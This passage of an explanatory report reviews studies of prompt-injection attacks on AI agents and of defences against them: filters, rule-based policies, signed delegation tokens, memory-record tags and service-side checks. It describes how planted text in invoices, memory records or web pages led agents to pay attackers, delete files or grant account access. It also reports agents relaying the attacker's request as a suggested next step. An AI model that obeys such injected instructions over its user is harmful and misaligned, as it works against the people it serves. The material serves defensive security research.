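The human testers were more than 500 people competing for $20,000 in prizes. They knew less because, although they could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls, nobody told them that a defence might be running. In each of the 29 scenarios that both the contestants and the automated search attempted, at least one person succeeded. The search succeeded in 69% of them, but this compares one search with the combined results of many people. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

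These results are only indirect evidence about LLM judges, because Protect AI, PromptGuard and PIGuard are small classifiers trained on known attacks rather than general language models that assess whether an action fits the user's request.

### The same attackers without a defence

PIGuard reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 30% to 0%. The adaptive search succeeded 100% of the time against the undefended agent and 71% of the time against the agent with PIGuard, so the filter still prevented 29% of the attacks.

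A defence tested adaptively must therefore be set against an undefended agent tested adaptively, with the same attacker and the same number of attempts. The useful figure is then:

share of attacks prevented = 1 − (success with the defence ÷ success without it)

Nasr and colleagues make this comparison for the defences they tested in AgentDojo, but not for most of the others. The table gives their results for two models.

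| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro: adaptive attack success | Legitimate tasks completed | GPT-5 Mini: adaptive attack success | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 74.2% | 75% | 72.2% |
| Spotlighting | 99% | 75.3% | 47% | 76.3% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 95% | 73.2% | 69% | 75.3% |
| PromptGuard | 94% | 72.2% | 75% | 77.3% |
| Protect AI | 90% | 39.2% | 81% | 42.3% |
| Model Armor | 90% | 58.8% | 56% | 60.8% |
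| MELON | 89% | 57.7% | 71% | 66.0% |
| PIGuard | 71% | 39.2% | 49% | 53.6% |

With Gemini, the agent completed 47% fewer legitimate tasks when PIGuard was in place. PIGuard also slowed the attacker down, raising the median number of attempts before the first success from 13 to 46 among the scenarios where the search succeeded.

Even without a defence, GPT-5 Mini resisted all the fixed attacks, so those attacks could not show whether any defence helped. Under the adaptive search, PIGuard and Spotlighting each prevented about a third of the attacks on GPT-5 Mini. Nasr and colleagues expect that an attacker with a larger budget would break these combinations of model and defence too. They also warn that results vary a lot between runs of the search, which may be why Spotlighting helped GPT-5 Mini but not Gemini.

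MetaSecAlign is a fine-tuned version of Llama 3.3 70B. The fine-tuning reduced the success rate of fixed attacks from 35% to 5%, but that of adaptive attacks only from 100% to 96%.

The human contest also included undefended versions of its challenges, but comparisons with these are harder to interpret. Adding MELON lowered the share of submissions that succeeded in five of six model settings, in one case from 11.1% to 0.4%. With PromptGuard, the share was higher than without it in five of six, in one case 23.8% compared with 9.3%. A filter is unlikely to make an agent more likely to follow injected instructions, so the increase probably reflects differences in who took part or how much practice they had. The contest also tested each defence on only one combination of user task and attack goal.

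### An attacker who doesn't know which defence is running

The automated attacker in *AutoDojo* has much less information. It can write to something the agent will read, such as a hotel review or a bill, and learns only how often each version of the injection works. It knows what kinds of defence exist but not which one the agent uses. It revises each injection over six rounds.

The results below are for GPT-4o-mini. PIGuard, Protect AI and DataFilter screen what the agent reads, while the last four defences restrict what it can do.

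| Defence | Fixed attacks | Adapted attacks | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Protect AI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
| Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

Adapted attacks sometimes do worse than fixed ones in *AutoDojo* because it reports results only for newly written injections. A real attacker could keep whichever version worked best, and would then succeed at least 58.6% of the time without a defence. Whether the baseline is this rate or the one for new injections alone, PIGuard prevented about half of the attacks but also a third of the legitimate tasks.

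DRIFT is the closest of these defences to an LLM judge. It plans the agent's actions in advance and also has a language model check for instructions that conflict with the user's task. Adapted attacks more than doubled the attack success rate to 6.4%, still far below the 52.4% rate without a defence.

*AutoDojo* also tested a larger model, DeepSeek-v4-Pro. With no defence, fixed attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time. PIGuard reduced this to 0.0% but also cut the share of legitimate tasks completed from 89.5% to 54.4%. Adapted attacks still succeeded against PIGuard 8.2% of the time, more often than fixed attacks had against the undefended agent.

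This shows that the 0.0% was misleading, but PIGuard may still have helped, because adapted attacks might have succeeded more often without it. *AutoDojo* shows the success rate with no defence only in a chart, but it gives exact figures for the smaller DeepSeek-v4-Flash. Adapted attacks on that model succeeded 16.5% of the time with no defence and 10.5% with PIGuard. The filter cut successful attacks by about a third, and completed tasks fell by about half.

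When *AutoDojo* also gave the attacker the PIGuard filter's scores and the reason each attempt had failed, the attacker's success rate on GPT-4o-mini fell from 28.0% to 23.4%. The attacker concentrated on passing the filter, and its text became less effective at steering the agent.

### Why vague requests help the attacker

*AutoDojo* sorts users' requests much as *Trident* does, by how much they leave to outside content. Some requests leave nothing open, some leave only details such as whom to pay, and some leave the action itself, as when a user asks the agent to do everything on an online to-do list. The table shows how often adapted attacks succeeded against GPT-4o-mini.

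| What the user leaves open | No defence | PIGuard | Protect AI | Progent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.3% | 17.3% | 3.9% | 3.1% |
| Details | 60.5% | 31.1% | 18.5% | 10.1% |
| The action itself | 79.2% | 54.2% | 45.8% | 8.3% |

An injection usually has to include text that reads as an instruction when the user's request specifies everything, because it must get the agent to do something extra. But if the request leaves the action open, the agent is already looking for something to do, and the attacker can supply it as ordinary content, leaving little for a filter that looks for instructions to detect. PIGuard had removed the fixed injection from *AutoDojo*'s bill, but the adapted version, like Pai's camouflaged text, contained nothing that looked like an attack. PIGuard passed it unchanged, and the agent paid the attacker.

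Vague requests also make the undefended agent more vulnerable, so only part of the increase comes from the filters failing. PIGuard prevented about half of the attacks on the two more specific kinds of request and about a third of those on the vaguest.

The last row covers only 24 attack cases, from four user requests. PIGuard's results on AgentDyn followed the same order, with 114 attack cases in the vaguest category. However, in one of AgentDyn's three groups of tasks, undefended agents were about equally vulnerable to attacks on every kind of request.

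Progent held up because it often allows only reading when the user's request doesn't name an action. This blocks a payment however the attacker describes it, but can also block the user's own task. On AgentDyn, it reduced the success rate of adapted attacks on GPT-4o-mini from 59.1% to 12.7%, but the agent completed only 6.7% of legitimate tasks, compared with 46.7% without the defence.

### The retest of Progent

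In *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025), ordinary software checks each tool call against rules about which tools and values the agent may use. The checking procedure is fixed, but the rules can change. A language model writes them from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent reads new material. Another program checks whether a change would permit anything new. If not, the change takes effect automatically. Otherwise, a person decides whether to approve it, or a setting accepts or rejects all such changes.

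Shi and colleagues reported that Progent reduced the success of AgentDojo's fixed attacks from 39.9% to 1.0%. The model that writes Progent's rules is an obvious target for an attacker who knows the design. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* tested an attack that the researchers wrote by hand to persuade this model to permit the attacker's action. Both the agent and the rule-writing model were Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model. The table shows averages over three runs.

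| Tasks | No defence, fixed attack | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

Progent clearly helped against the fixed attack, but the share of tasks completed under attack fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and each task needed about 15 times as many model calls. The Workspace tasks add nothing to the comparison because the agent ignored their injections even without a defence.

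The adaptive result is much weaker evidence. The researchers acknowledge that they tried only one attack template on one small model, and did not test an optimised attack or one that used only actions Progent already allowed. They also suspect that making the injection look harmless to the rule-writing model made the agent less likely to follow it. The low rate may therefore be due as much to a weak attack as to a strong defence. The researchers work for LaunchSafe, which is building security tools on the same principle as Progent.

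There is no test of the adaptive attack on an undefended agent, so its 2.6% success rate against Progent doesn't show how much Progent helped. If the attack had succeeded 25% of the time without Progent, then Progent would have prevented about nine in ten of those successes, but if it had succeeded only 3% of the time, Progent would have prevented hardly any.

*RAISED* (2026), a study of training agents to resist injections, used an automated adaptive attacker that made no progress against most combinations of model and defence. The study doesn't count those runs as evidence of robustness, because failing to find an attack doesn't show that none exists.

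*AutoDojo* provides the comparison that the Progent retest lacks. Its adapted attacks succeeded less often with Progent on all five models for which it gives full figures:

| Model | No defence | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 52.4% | 7.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 34.7% | 3.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash | 16.5% | 4.6% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 8.7% | 1.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.8% | 0.5% |

This is better evidence that Progent works, although *AutoDojo* developed the attacks against a version of Progent that used a different rule-writing model from the version in the final test. An attacker who could practise on the final version might do better. *AutoDojo* also ran each test only once, so the small difference for Haiku means little.

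### Other adaptive tests and their baselines

Two narrower studies also ran adaptive attacks on the undefended agent. *CounterSteer* (2026) presents a defence that alters a model's internal state to make it less likely to follow injected instructions. It reports that, under *AutoDojo*'s attacker, attacks on both of its main models succeeded about a quarter as often with the defence as without it.

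*The Model Knows Better* (2026) tested a defence for groups of medical agents in which a checking model compares claims with the observations in the case. An attacker who could revise an injection up to five times, but didn't know about the defence, succeeded in 54–84% of cases without the defence and 27–35% with it. Attacks designed around the defence, but not revised in response to results, succeeded in 19–52% of cases without it and 3–14% with it. In this study, being able to revise the injection helped attackers more than knowing about the defence.

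*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tests defences against an attacker who controls a pop-up on a web page, knows how the defence works and has up to ten attempts to get past it. Across the defences, these attacks succeeded about 92% of the time on average. The researchers tested undefended agents only with fixed pop-ups, which succeeded 89.3% of the time against agents that read the page's code as well as a screenshot, and 92.0% against agents that saw only the screenshot. The paper therefore lacks a fully matched baseline. That matters less here, because even if every attack would have succeeded without the defences, they prevented only about 8% of attacks on average.

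One of these defences, DeAction, is an LLM judge that compares each proposed action with the user's task. For agents that saw only screenshots, adapting the attack raised its success rate against DeAction from 60.9% to 88.3%. For agents that also read the page's code, the rate rose only from 70.4% to 74.1%, but DeAction raised false alarms in 43 of 60 harmless runs. The judge in these tests was a small model, Qwen3-VL-8B, so a stronger one might do better.

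Measured attack success also depends on how strong the attacker is. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) tested models with no added defences, using attack goals that were harmless but unrelated to the user's request. When weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Gemini 4 Argon resisted in every scenario for 150 attempts. When Argon ran the attack, it succeeded in 13% of scenarios within 150 attempts and 34% within 320. If the undefended baseline were the weaker attackers' zero, any defence would look unnecessary, and a defence tested against a stronger attacker would look harmful by comparison.

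## Signed delegation tokens for agents

Adaptive attackers usually succeed by rewording an injection until a filter or a model lets it through. Rewording doesn't help against a delegation token, because the software that checks the token never reads the injection. A user can sign a token for a single agent, but agents often hand part of a job to other agents, which an injection can also mislead. A delegation chain limits the damage by giving each agent less authority than the one before it.

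### How a chain narrows

*AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes an Agent Identity Protocol that uses a token made of signed blocks. The user's system signs the first block, which limits what agents may do with the token, how much they may spend and how many times they may pass the job on, and sets when the permission ends. An agent that passes on part of the job adds a block and signs it with its own key. The new block names both agents, gives a reason for the handover and sets narrower limits. The agent can add this block without contacting the user or a central server.

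Each block's scope must be a subset of its parent's:

scope of block n ⊆ scope of block n − 1

A block also can't raise the spending limit or extend the expiry time. AIP rejects a token if any block breaks these rules.

The table shows a possible chain for the Contoso invoice, with invented values. The user asks an office agent to deal with the day's paperwork. The office agent passes the invoice to a bookkeeping agent, which passes the payment to a payment agent.

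| Field | Block 0 | Block 1 | Block 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed by | User | Office agent | Bookkeeping agent |
| Issued to | Office agent | Bookkeeping agent | Payment agent |
| Parent | None | Block 0 | Block 1 |
| Permitted actions | Read invoices, send email, pay any supplier on file | Read invoices, pay Contoso | Pay Contoso |
| Spending limit | $5,000 | $1,000 | $900 |
| Expires | 17:00 | 12:00 | 10:15 |
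| Handovers allowed | 2 | – | – |
| Reason | – | Settle Contoso's invoice | Make the payment |

The payment agent asks the bank's payment tool to send Contoso $900 and attaches all three blocks. Before any money moves, the tool's software checks five things:

1. Signatures: each block has a valid signature from the signer it names.
2. Parent links: each signature also covers a reference to the previous block, so nobody can move a block to a different chain.
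3. Scope: no block permits more than its parent, and the last block permits this payment.
4. Expiry: it is not yet 10:15.
5. Holder: the program making the request is the payment agent named in the last block.

Suppose the note in the invoice misleads the payment agent into trying to pay Alice. The signatures, parent links, expiry and holder are all valid, but the last block permits payments only to Contoso, so the tool refuses. The agent could add a block that permits payments to Alice, but that block would exceed its parent's scope. It could also leave out Block 2, since the first two blocks have a higher spending limit, but the holder check would then fail because Block 1 names the bookkeeping agent as the holder.

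The protection is weaker if the note misleads an agent earlier in the chain. If the office agent reads the invoice before it writes Block 1, the note could lead it to name the wrong supplier. The agent could name any supplier the company has paid before, but not Alice, who isn't on file.

AIP caps spending for each token separately and does not keep a running balance. The bookkeeping agent, with its own limit of $1,000, could therefore issue two tokens for $900 each, and both would pass the checks. Prakash leaves adding up the agents' spending to other software.

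AIP's blocks name the agent that receives the job, but a thief who copies a token may still be able to use it until it expires. Prakash relies on encrypted connections and one-time values to prevent this, and recommends tokens that last less than an hour.

### The case for signing operations

In *Authenticated Workflows*, Rajagopalan and Rao (2026) argue that the main defence should be signed operations rather than filters or judges that guess about text. An attacker can phrase the same request in endless ways, and a filter or judge has to be right about each one, whereas a company can write down what its agents are allowed to do. Rajagopalan and Rao therefore accept that injections may mislead the model, and check each operation as it passes from one component to another. They claim that an attacker would have to break the cryptography, not just write a clever prompt, to break the system.

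In their design, every agent and every tool has its own key pair. A caller signs the arguments of a call together with the identifier of the policy that governs it:

signature = Sign(private key, arguments and policy identifier)

The receiving software verifies the signature, confirms that the policy is the one the signature covers, and then evaluates the call against that policy. It works out the effective policy itself, as the overlap between what the organisation's rules allow the caller and what the tool's own rules allow. A hijacked agent therefore can't supply a more generous policy. Delegation works in a similar way:

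delegated scope = what the delegator grants ∩ what the delegate already has

Signed calls also carry a sequence number, so a tool can reject a call it has already processed. A tool can require signed proof that an earlier step took place. For example, an export tool can require proof that a program anonymised the customer data. If an injection persuades the agent to skip that step, the agent can't produce the proof.

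This is a strong argument because the result doesn't depend on the wording of the attack. The result holds only if agents can't bypass the checks and attackers don't control the servers that store the keys and policies.

Rajagopalan and Rao tested the design on 174 attack cases and report that it caught every violation with no false positives. In one of their examples, a financial report contains planted instructions, and the agent that reads it requests a file called credentials.db. The request has a valid signature because the agent did make it. The file tool refuses the request because its policy forbids any file with "credential" in its name.

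The policy stops the attack, and the signature ensures that nobody has swapped the policy or changed the request. Rajagopalan and Rao classify ten of their eleven attack patterns, including prompt injection, as stopped by policy. Cryptography alone prevents only the eleventh, an attack on session identifiers. The perfect score therefore depends on the policy's author anticipating the dangerous request. For example, the rule about file names would not protect a password stored in settings.txt.

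The 174 cases come from 18 attack variants repeated across different agent frameworks, and Rajagopalan and Rao chose both the attacks and the policies. They don't report how often the attacks succeed in the same cases without the defence. The tests support the claim that the software enforces the policies it has, but they don't show how often a company's own policies would cover a new attack.

*Protecting Context and Prompts* (Rajagopalan and Rao, 2026), a companion paper, extends the scheme to the instructions that agents generate for each other. Each instruction carries the signatures of its parent instruction and the user's original request, and its policy is at least as strict as its parent's. Rajagopalan and Rao acknowledge that this doesn't verify intent or prevent misuse of legitimate permissions. They say the biggest limitation is that people have to write the policies, which they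 summarise as "garbage in, garbage out".

### What 600 rejected tokens measure

Prakash tested six kinds of attack on tokens, with 100 attempts at each. The table compares AIP with a plain signed token, which has a scope and an expiry time but no delegation chain, and with a system that uses no signatures.

| Attack | AIP | Plain signed token | No signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a tool outside the scope | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
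| Pass the job on too many times | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |
| Use an expired token | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| Use a token signed with the wrong key | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| Alter a token | Rejected | Rejected | Accepted |
| Leave out the reason for a handover | Rejected | Accepted | Accepted |

AIP rejected all 600 attempts, the plain tokens stopped 400, and the system without signatures stopped none. Prakash cites a 2025 scan of about 2,000 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to tools. None required authentication, so the comparison with a system without signatures is realistic in that respect.

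The plain tokens missed two kinds of attack because they have no rules about handovers. The limit on handovers is useful because it stops an agent from spreading its authority indefinitely. The required reason is a much weaker safeguard, because AIP only requires that the field not be empty and an attacker can enter any plausible text.

Because the checks follow fixed rules, repeating an attack 100 times adds little information. The result is still good evidence that the code meets its specification, which matters because small mistakes in checking signatures can be serious.

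All 600 attempts in this test used tokens that were invalid in some way, and no agent read any hostile text. The test is therefore not evidence about prompt injection, because an agent that obeys an injection normally holds a valid token and has no need to forge one. To measure the protection, an evaluator would have to give agents injections and count how many of the resulting calls fell outside the token's scope. Prakash acknowledges that calls inside the scope would pass, as would any call to a tool that skipped the checks. The test also included no legitimate requests, so it doesn't provide a false positive rate.

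The checks add very little delay. In a test with two agents running Gemini 2.5 Flash, AIP added an average of 2.35 milliseconds to jobs that took about 2.7 seconds. Rajagopalan and Rao put the delay from an optional check by a language model at 150 to 500 milliseconds per call.

### How much a hijacked agent can still do

A chain can be useful even if it never prevents an injection from working, because it limits what the hijacked agent can do next. Dantuluri and Sundi (2026) set out to measure that limit in *Delegation Without Trust*. They assume the attacker completely controls the model's output, and ask which actions the attacker can still take.

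Dantuluri and Sundi's baseline is a bearer token that agents pass to each other unchanged and that works for whoever holds it. They found that three popular toolkits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, don't limit delegated authority by default, so developers who want such limits have to add them.

In Dantuluri and Sundi's own system, every handover and tool call goes through a server called a broker. The broker issues a new token with a narrower scope, rather than letting agents write their own blocks, and ties it to the identity of the program that will use it. A stolen copy fails when another program presents it, unless the thief can also pass as the original program. When Dantuluri and Sundi tested that case, the stolen token worked. The broker rejected all 200,000 random or altered tokens, as any sound signature scheme should.

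In a simulation of 2,000 random delegations in a system with 8,100 possible actions, a compromised agent with a bearer token could reach all 8,100. With the broker, it could reach an average of 1.5, which were exactly the actions in the task it had received.

This result follows almost directly from the design. If the broker permits only the actions on a list, a hijacked agent can perform only those actions. The figure of 1.5 is the average length of the lists the simulation generated, and a real bookkeeping agent might need hundreds of permissions. The more useful finding is that the agent's reach depends on its task, not the size of the system, so adding tools elsewhere doesn't make a compromised agent more dangerous. The tests used no live model, and both researchers work for VotalAI, which sells a product built on the same principles.

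A count of actions also says little about harm. One of the few actions that remain may be the payment.

Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, looks at harm more directly and adds a rule that simple scope narrowing lacks. An agent may have good reasons to read confidential files and to send email outside the company, but together these permissions let it steal the files. Muruaga's scopes therefore have four parts: permitted resources (R), permitted types of action (A), permitted classes of data (D), and forbidden combinations of actions (X). When one agent delegates to another, the software combines their scopes like this:

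(R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Each delegation in the chain can remove permissions or add prohibitions, but it cannot grant new permissions or lift existing prohibitions. The software keeps a history of the session and blocks any action that would complete a forbidden combination of actions.

Muruaga tested this on InjecAgent, a set of 1,054 recorded attack cases.

| Attack | No check | All forbidden pairs listed | One pair missing |
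|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft (544 cases) | 100% | 0% | 39.9% |
| Direct harm (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% | 82.0% |

Data theft takes two steps, reading and sending, so a rule about pairs of calls can catch it. Direct harm often takes only one call, of a type that the agent is allowed to make, and in 308 of the 510 cases nothing blocked it. Stopping these attacks would require checking the values in the call, such as the payee, which Muruaga leaves to other tools. The rule also depends on a complete list of pairs, since the last column shows that leaving out a single pair let 217 of the data thefts through.

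No model made any decisions in this test. The test started from the assumption that the agent had already obeyed the injection, and a program checked whether the rules would block the attacker's call. The 100% baseline reflects that assumption, not how often agents obey injections. The fall from 100% to 0% therefore measures how well the rules contain a hijacked agent, and the benefit in practice also depends on how often injections hijack it.

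A second test used live agents in AgentDojo. Muruaga inserted the attacker's call after the agent's first legitimate one, to simulate a fully compromised model. The defence cut the success rate of attempts to send data or money out from 75–100%, depending on the type of task, to zero. The rate fell from 38.6% to 4.0% for destructive actions, and from 90.5% to 12.1% for unwanted changes, such as new calendar events. Most of the attacks that still worked created calendar events during tasks that already allowed the agent to write to the calendar.

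Utility fell substantially. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, it dropped by 8.6 percentage points, from about 84% to about 76%, when a simulated user granted the requests for approval, and by 13.9 points when the system refused them. When approvals were granted, the loss ranged from almost nothing on travel tasks to 13 points on Slack tasks. These figures come from AgentDojo, so they don't measure the loss of utility on InjecAgent.

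Muruaga also ran Progent, the rule-based defence from the earlier retests, on the same tasks with hand-written rules. No attacks succeeded against either system, and their utility was about equal. AgentDojo's tasks use a single agent, so they don't test the narrowing of authority between agents, the main thing a delegation chain adds. Muruaga tested that separately in 99 artificial chains of two to eight handovers, and the software made the expected decision in all of them.

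Rules that forbid combinations of actions have two other weaknesses. The action history resets each session, so an agent can read a file in one session and send it in the next. A task may also require a forbidden pair, in which case the user's declared purpose can lift the ban before the session begins. For example, paying an invoice involves reading a document and then sending money, so the user would have to lift a ban on that pair, and the rule would no longer prevent a payment to Alice.

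### Approving a tool and approving a call

For high-impact actions, Muruaga's system requires a separate approval token. The token contains a digest of the action, the target and all the parameters, so it authorises one exact call, and it works only once. A simpler system might ask the user to approve the use of a tool, such as "allow one payment". *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) proves that the choice between approving an exact call and approving the use of a tool can determine whether private data leaks.

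Dongol compares two versions of an agent that follow the same plan under the same checks, one whose model may obey injections and one whose model never does. The first is secure if it lets an attacker distinguish only between private values that the second would also let them distinguish. This definition allows agents to share some data as part of their job, such as telling people when the user is free.

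The proof concerns an agent that repeatedly reads an email, gets the user's approval for a reply and sends it. The agent also holds private data that it never sends under the plan. Suppose an attacker's email tells the agent to send that data, and the model obeys just after the user has approved a reply.

If the user approved the email tool rather than a specific message, the next email may contain anything. If the attacker's message goes out first, it includes the private data and uses up the approval, so the system blocks the reply that the user wanted to send.

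If the user approved the exact call, the system blocks any message that differs from the approved reply. Dongol proves that this version is secure against every injected instruction to send a message, provided the attacker sees only the content and order of messages and the model eventually stops obeying injections. The user's replies still arrive. The proof assistant Isabelle checked these results.

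Even with exact approvals, an attacker who can also observe timing may learn whether the private data is identical to the approved reply. If it is, the injected call matches the approval and the reply leaves one step early. Otherwise, the reply leaves at the usual time. This is a much narrower leak than receiving the data itself.

Limits on the number of calls have the same weakness as approvals for a tool. If an agent may send one email per session, an injected instruction can make it use up that allowance before it sends the legitimate email. Dongol shows that sending the planned email before the agent reads any outside text prevents this, because the allowance is then already used up.

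The proofs cover only data leaks, and only in agents that fix their plan before reading untrusted content, not in agents whose model chooses each step as it goes. The basic difference still matters for a payment, because an injected payment to Alice can use an approval for "one payment of up to $900" before the payment to Contoso does, but it can't use an approval for "$900 to Contoso".

Dongol assumes the attacker can't influence the user's approval, so the result doesn't cover cases where the agent copies Alice's name from the note and this leads the user to approve "$900 to Alice".

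## Valid signatures on hostile content

An attacker doesn't need to forge a signature if a trusted component will sign the attacker's text. Leong tested this case alongside ordinary forgeries in *Instruction Self-Arbitration Is Not a Trust Boundary*. The agents managed files and kept a memory, and the attacker planted an instruction in a memory record to try to get files deleted. The figures below come from the corrected version of October 2026, which replaced an enforcement test in the August version that never carried out any deletions.

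### Checking memory records and deletions

Leong's reference monitor checks each record before the model reads it. A program that writes a legitimate record attaches a message authentication code, a short tag calculated from the record and a secret key:

tag = HMAC(secret key, record)

NIST's *The Keyed-Hash Message Authentication Code (HMAC)* (2008) sets out this method, which uses a hash function to condense the key and the record into the tag. The monitor recalculates the tag with its own copy of the key and rejects the record if the two tags differ. An attacker without the key can't produce a matching tag for an altered record.

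Anyone who can check a tag can also make one, so a valid tag proves that one of the key's holders made it but, unlike a digital signature, doesn't prove which one. Leong still calls these records "signed", and so does this section.

Because a copied record keeps its valid tag, each record also includes the time it was written. The monitor rejects records that are more than 300 seconds old or that it has already accepted.

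A separate check applies when the model tries to delete something. Before the model runs, the software issues a single-use token that names the delete tool, a folder (in these trials, one for temporary files) and an expiry time. The model never sees the token. When the model calls the delete tool, the monitor compares the path in the call with the folder in the token.

### What the 1,350 trials measure

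Leong ran nine scenarios 50 times each with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The software deleted real files in a test directory, and comparing the directory before and after each trial showed which files were missing. In the table, a deputy is a trusted tool that puts a valid tag on a record containing a hostile instruction.

| Scenario | Trials | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forged, altered, out-of-date, reused or unsigned record | 750 | All rejected before the model ran |
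| Deputy, no token | 150 | 123 attempts at a restricted action, all denied |
| Deputy with token, target outside the folder | 36 | 31 attempts, all denied |
| Deputy with token, path that leads back out of the folder | 36 | 21 attempts, all denied |
| Deputy with token, link inside the folder that points outside it | 36 | 34 attempts, all denied |
| Deputy with token, target inside the folder | 42 | Files deleted in 31 trials |
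| Legitimate deletion inside the folder | 150 | Files deleted in 120 trials |
| Legitimate request to list or archive files | 150 | Agent used a tool in 146 trials |

The monitor rejected all 750 bad records, and no trial removed a file outside a token's scope. Leong describes these results as a test of correct functioning, not of robustness. A record with the wrong tag fails the comparison every time, so repeating the test adds little. The 750 trials ended before any model ran, so they could not have removed a file. The evidence for the claim about scope comes mainly from the 108 trials in which a deputy with a token named a target outside the folder.

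Leong compared two ways of checking a path in those 108 trials. One reads only the text of the path, while the other first works out where any links lead. The text-only check would have allowed all 34 attempts that used a link, and files outside the folder would have disappeared in 28 of the 36 trials. The monitor used the stricter check, so the perfect score depended on a detail that another developer could easily get wrong.

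An adaptive attacker would look for mistakes of this kind, but nobody in these trials revised an attack after seeing it fail. Leong reports another 473 attacks, but 440 never reached the monitor, and the software recorded them as failures. The other 33 exposed one bug. The monitor accepted a record dated ten minutes in the future, because it calculated a negative age and treated the record as fresh. Exploiting the bug required the secret key, and Leong has fixed the bug. The tests didn't cover stolen keys or tokens, simultaneous requests, or a deputy that can issue its own tokens.

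The trials had no undefended arm, so they don't measure how many attacks would have succeeded without the monitor. In a separate test with a forged record in memory, GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-4.1-nano and GPT-5.1 tried to delete files at least 99% of the time, while Claude Haiku 4.5 never did. The baseline success rate also depends heavily on the attack's wording and on what counts as success. Across 50 differently worded attacks on 29 models, it averaged 1.2% under the rule Leong fixed in advance and 20.2% if any deletion call counted.

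Attackers can also inject instructions through fake tool results. A monitor that checks only memory records lets these through to the model.

### Why the deputy succeeded

The deputy's 31 successful deletions involved no cryptographic failure. A trusted tool had made the tag, the software had issued the token, and the files were in the permitted folder. The monitor applied its policy correctly, but the policy had no rule for distinguishing a deletion the owner wanted from one an attacker had suggested. Legitimate deletions went through at a similar rate, 120 of 150.

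The figure of 31 probably understates the problem. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each deleted files in all 14 of their trials, while Claude Sonnet 5 did so in only 3 of 14. Leong later found that a limit on output length had cut off many of Claude's responses. With a higher limit, Claude deleted files in 8 of 14 trials, which raised the total for the three models to 36 of 42. Claude also carried out 49 of 50 legitimate deletions, up from 25, so much of its apparent caution had come from the limit.

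The same failure can occur wherever a trusted program collects material that other people wrote. A program that imports emails into an agent's memory has to tag them before the agent can use them. The tag shows that the program imported the email, but it also covers any instruction the email contains. If the next component treats the tag as permission to follow that instruction, the attacker gains authority without access to a key.

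*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar case involving several agents. A user authorises an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message contains an instruction to forward data. The agent passes this job to a finance agent but doesn't pass on the read-only limit. The tool at the end of the chain receives a valid credential and carries out the action. It can verify which agent called it, but it can't detect that the email caused the call.

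### The confused deputy in a browser

In 1988, the computer scientist Norman Hardy described the original confused deputy, a compiler that had permission to write to a billing file. The compiler also let users name its output file, so a user with no right to change the billing file could overwrite it by entering its name. Nothing checked whether the compiler's permission, which came from one party, was meant to cover a file chosen by another.

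Hossen (2026), in *The Agent Clicks Approve*, reproduced this structure with browser agents running Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5. The agents worked in a session that the test service treated as the user's own, so every request they sent carried the user's authority. The attacker controlled a two-sentence note on a page the agent had to read. The note led the agent to approve an outside application's access to the user's account in one scenario, and to register an outside web address to receive the account's billing events in the other.

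| Condition | Action completed |
|---|---|
| Hostile note, no defence | 73 of 73 runs |
| Hostile note, service checks the request against the task | 0 of 70 |
| Harmless note | 0 of 92 |
| Task names the action, service checks the request | 73 of 73 |

The check ran at the service, outside the agent. Before each run, the service received a list of what the user's task had authorised, such as one application's access to one account, and it rejected everything else. The agents still sent the attacker's request in all 70 runs, and the service rejected it each time. As in Leong's trials, the rejections follow from the design, and the notes didn't change in response to the check. But Hossen also ran the same attacks without the check, and they always succeeded, so the benefit is clear here.

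An instruction to the model was much less reliable. Hossen told Haiku that only the user's task could authorise an approval, but 7 of 10 attacks still succeeded. On an earlier set of pages, which labelled the note as untrusted, only 1 of 10 succeeded. Testing only on the labelled pages would have made the instruction look like a strong defence.

The list also has to name both the application and the account. In another test, the user's task named one account and the page requested access to a different one. Haiku submitted the page's account in all 5 runs, and GPT-5.5 did so in none of its 8. The service rejected Haiku's requests only because the list named the account.

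This precision can also block legitimate tasks. If a user asks the agent to complete whatever setup tasks a page contains, the request includes no web address, so the service rejects genuine addresses as well as hostile ones. The user then has to repeat the request with the address included.

Blocking the agent may also pass the problem to the user. In 49 of the 53 blocked runs of the account-access scenario, the agent's final report listed the approval as a next step. A user who trusted the report could grant the access themselves, and the service would have no basis for rejecting it.

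### A trusted agent with valid keys

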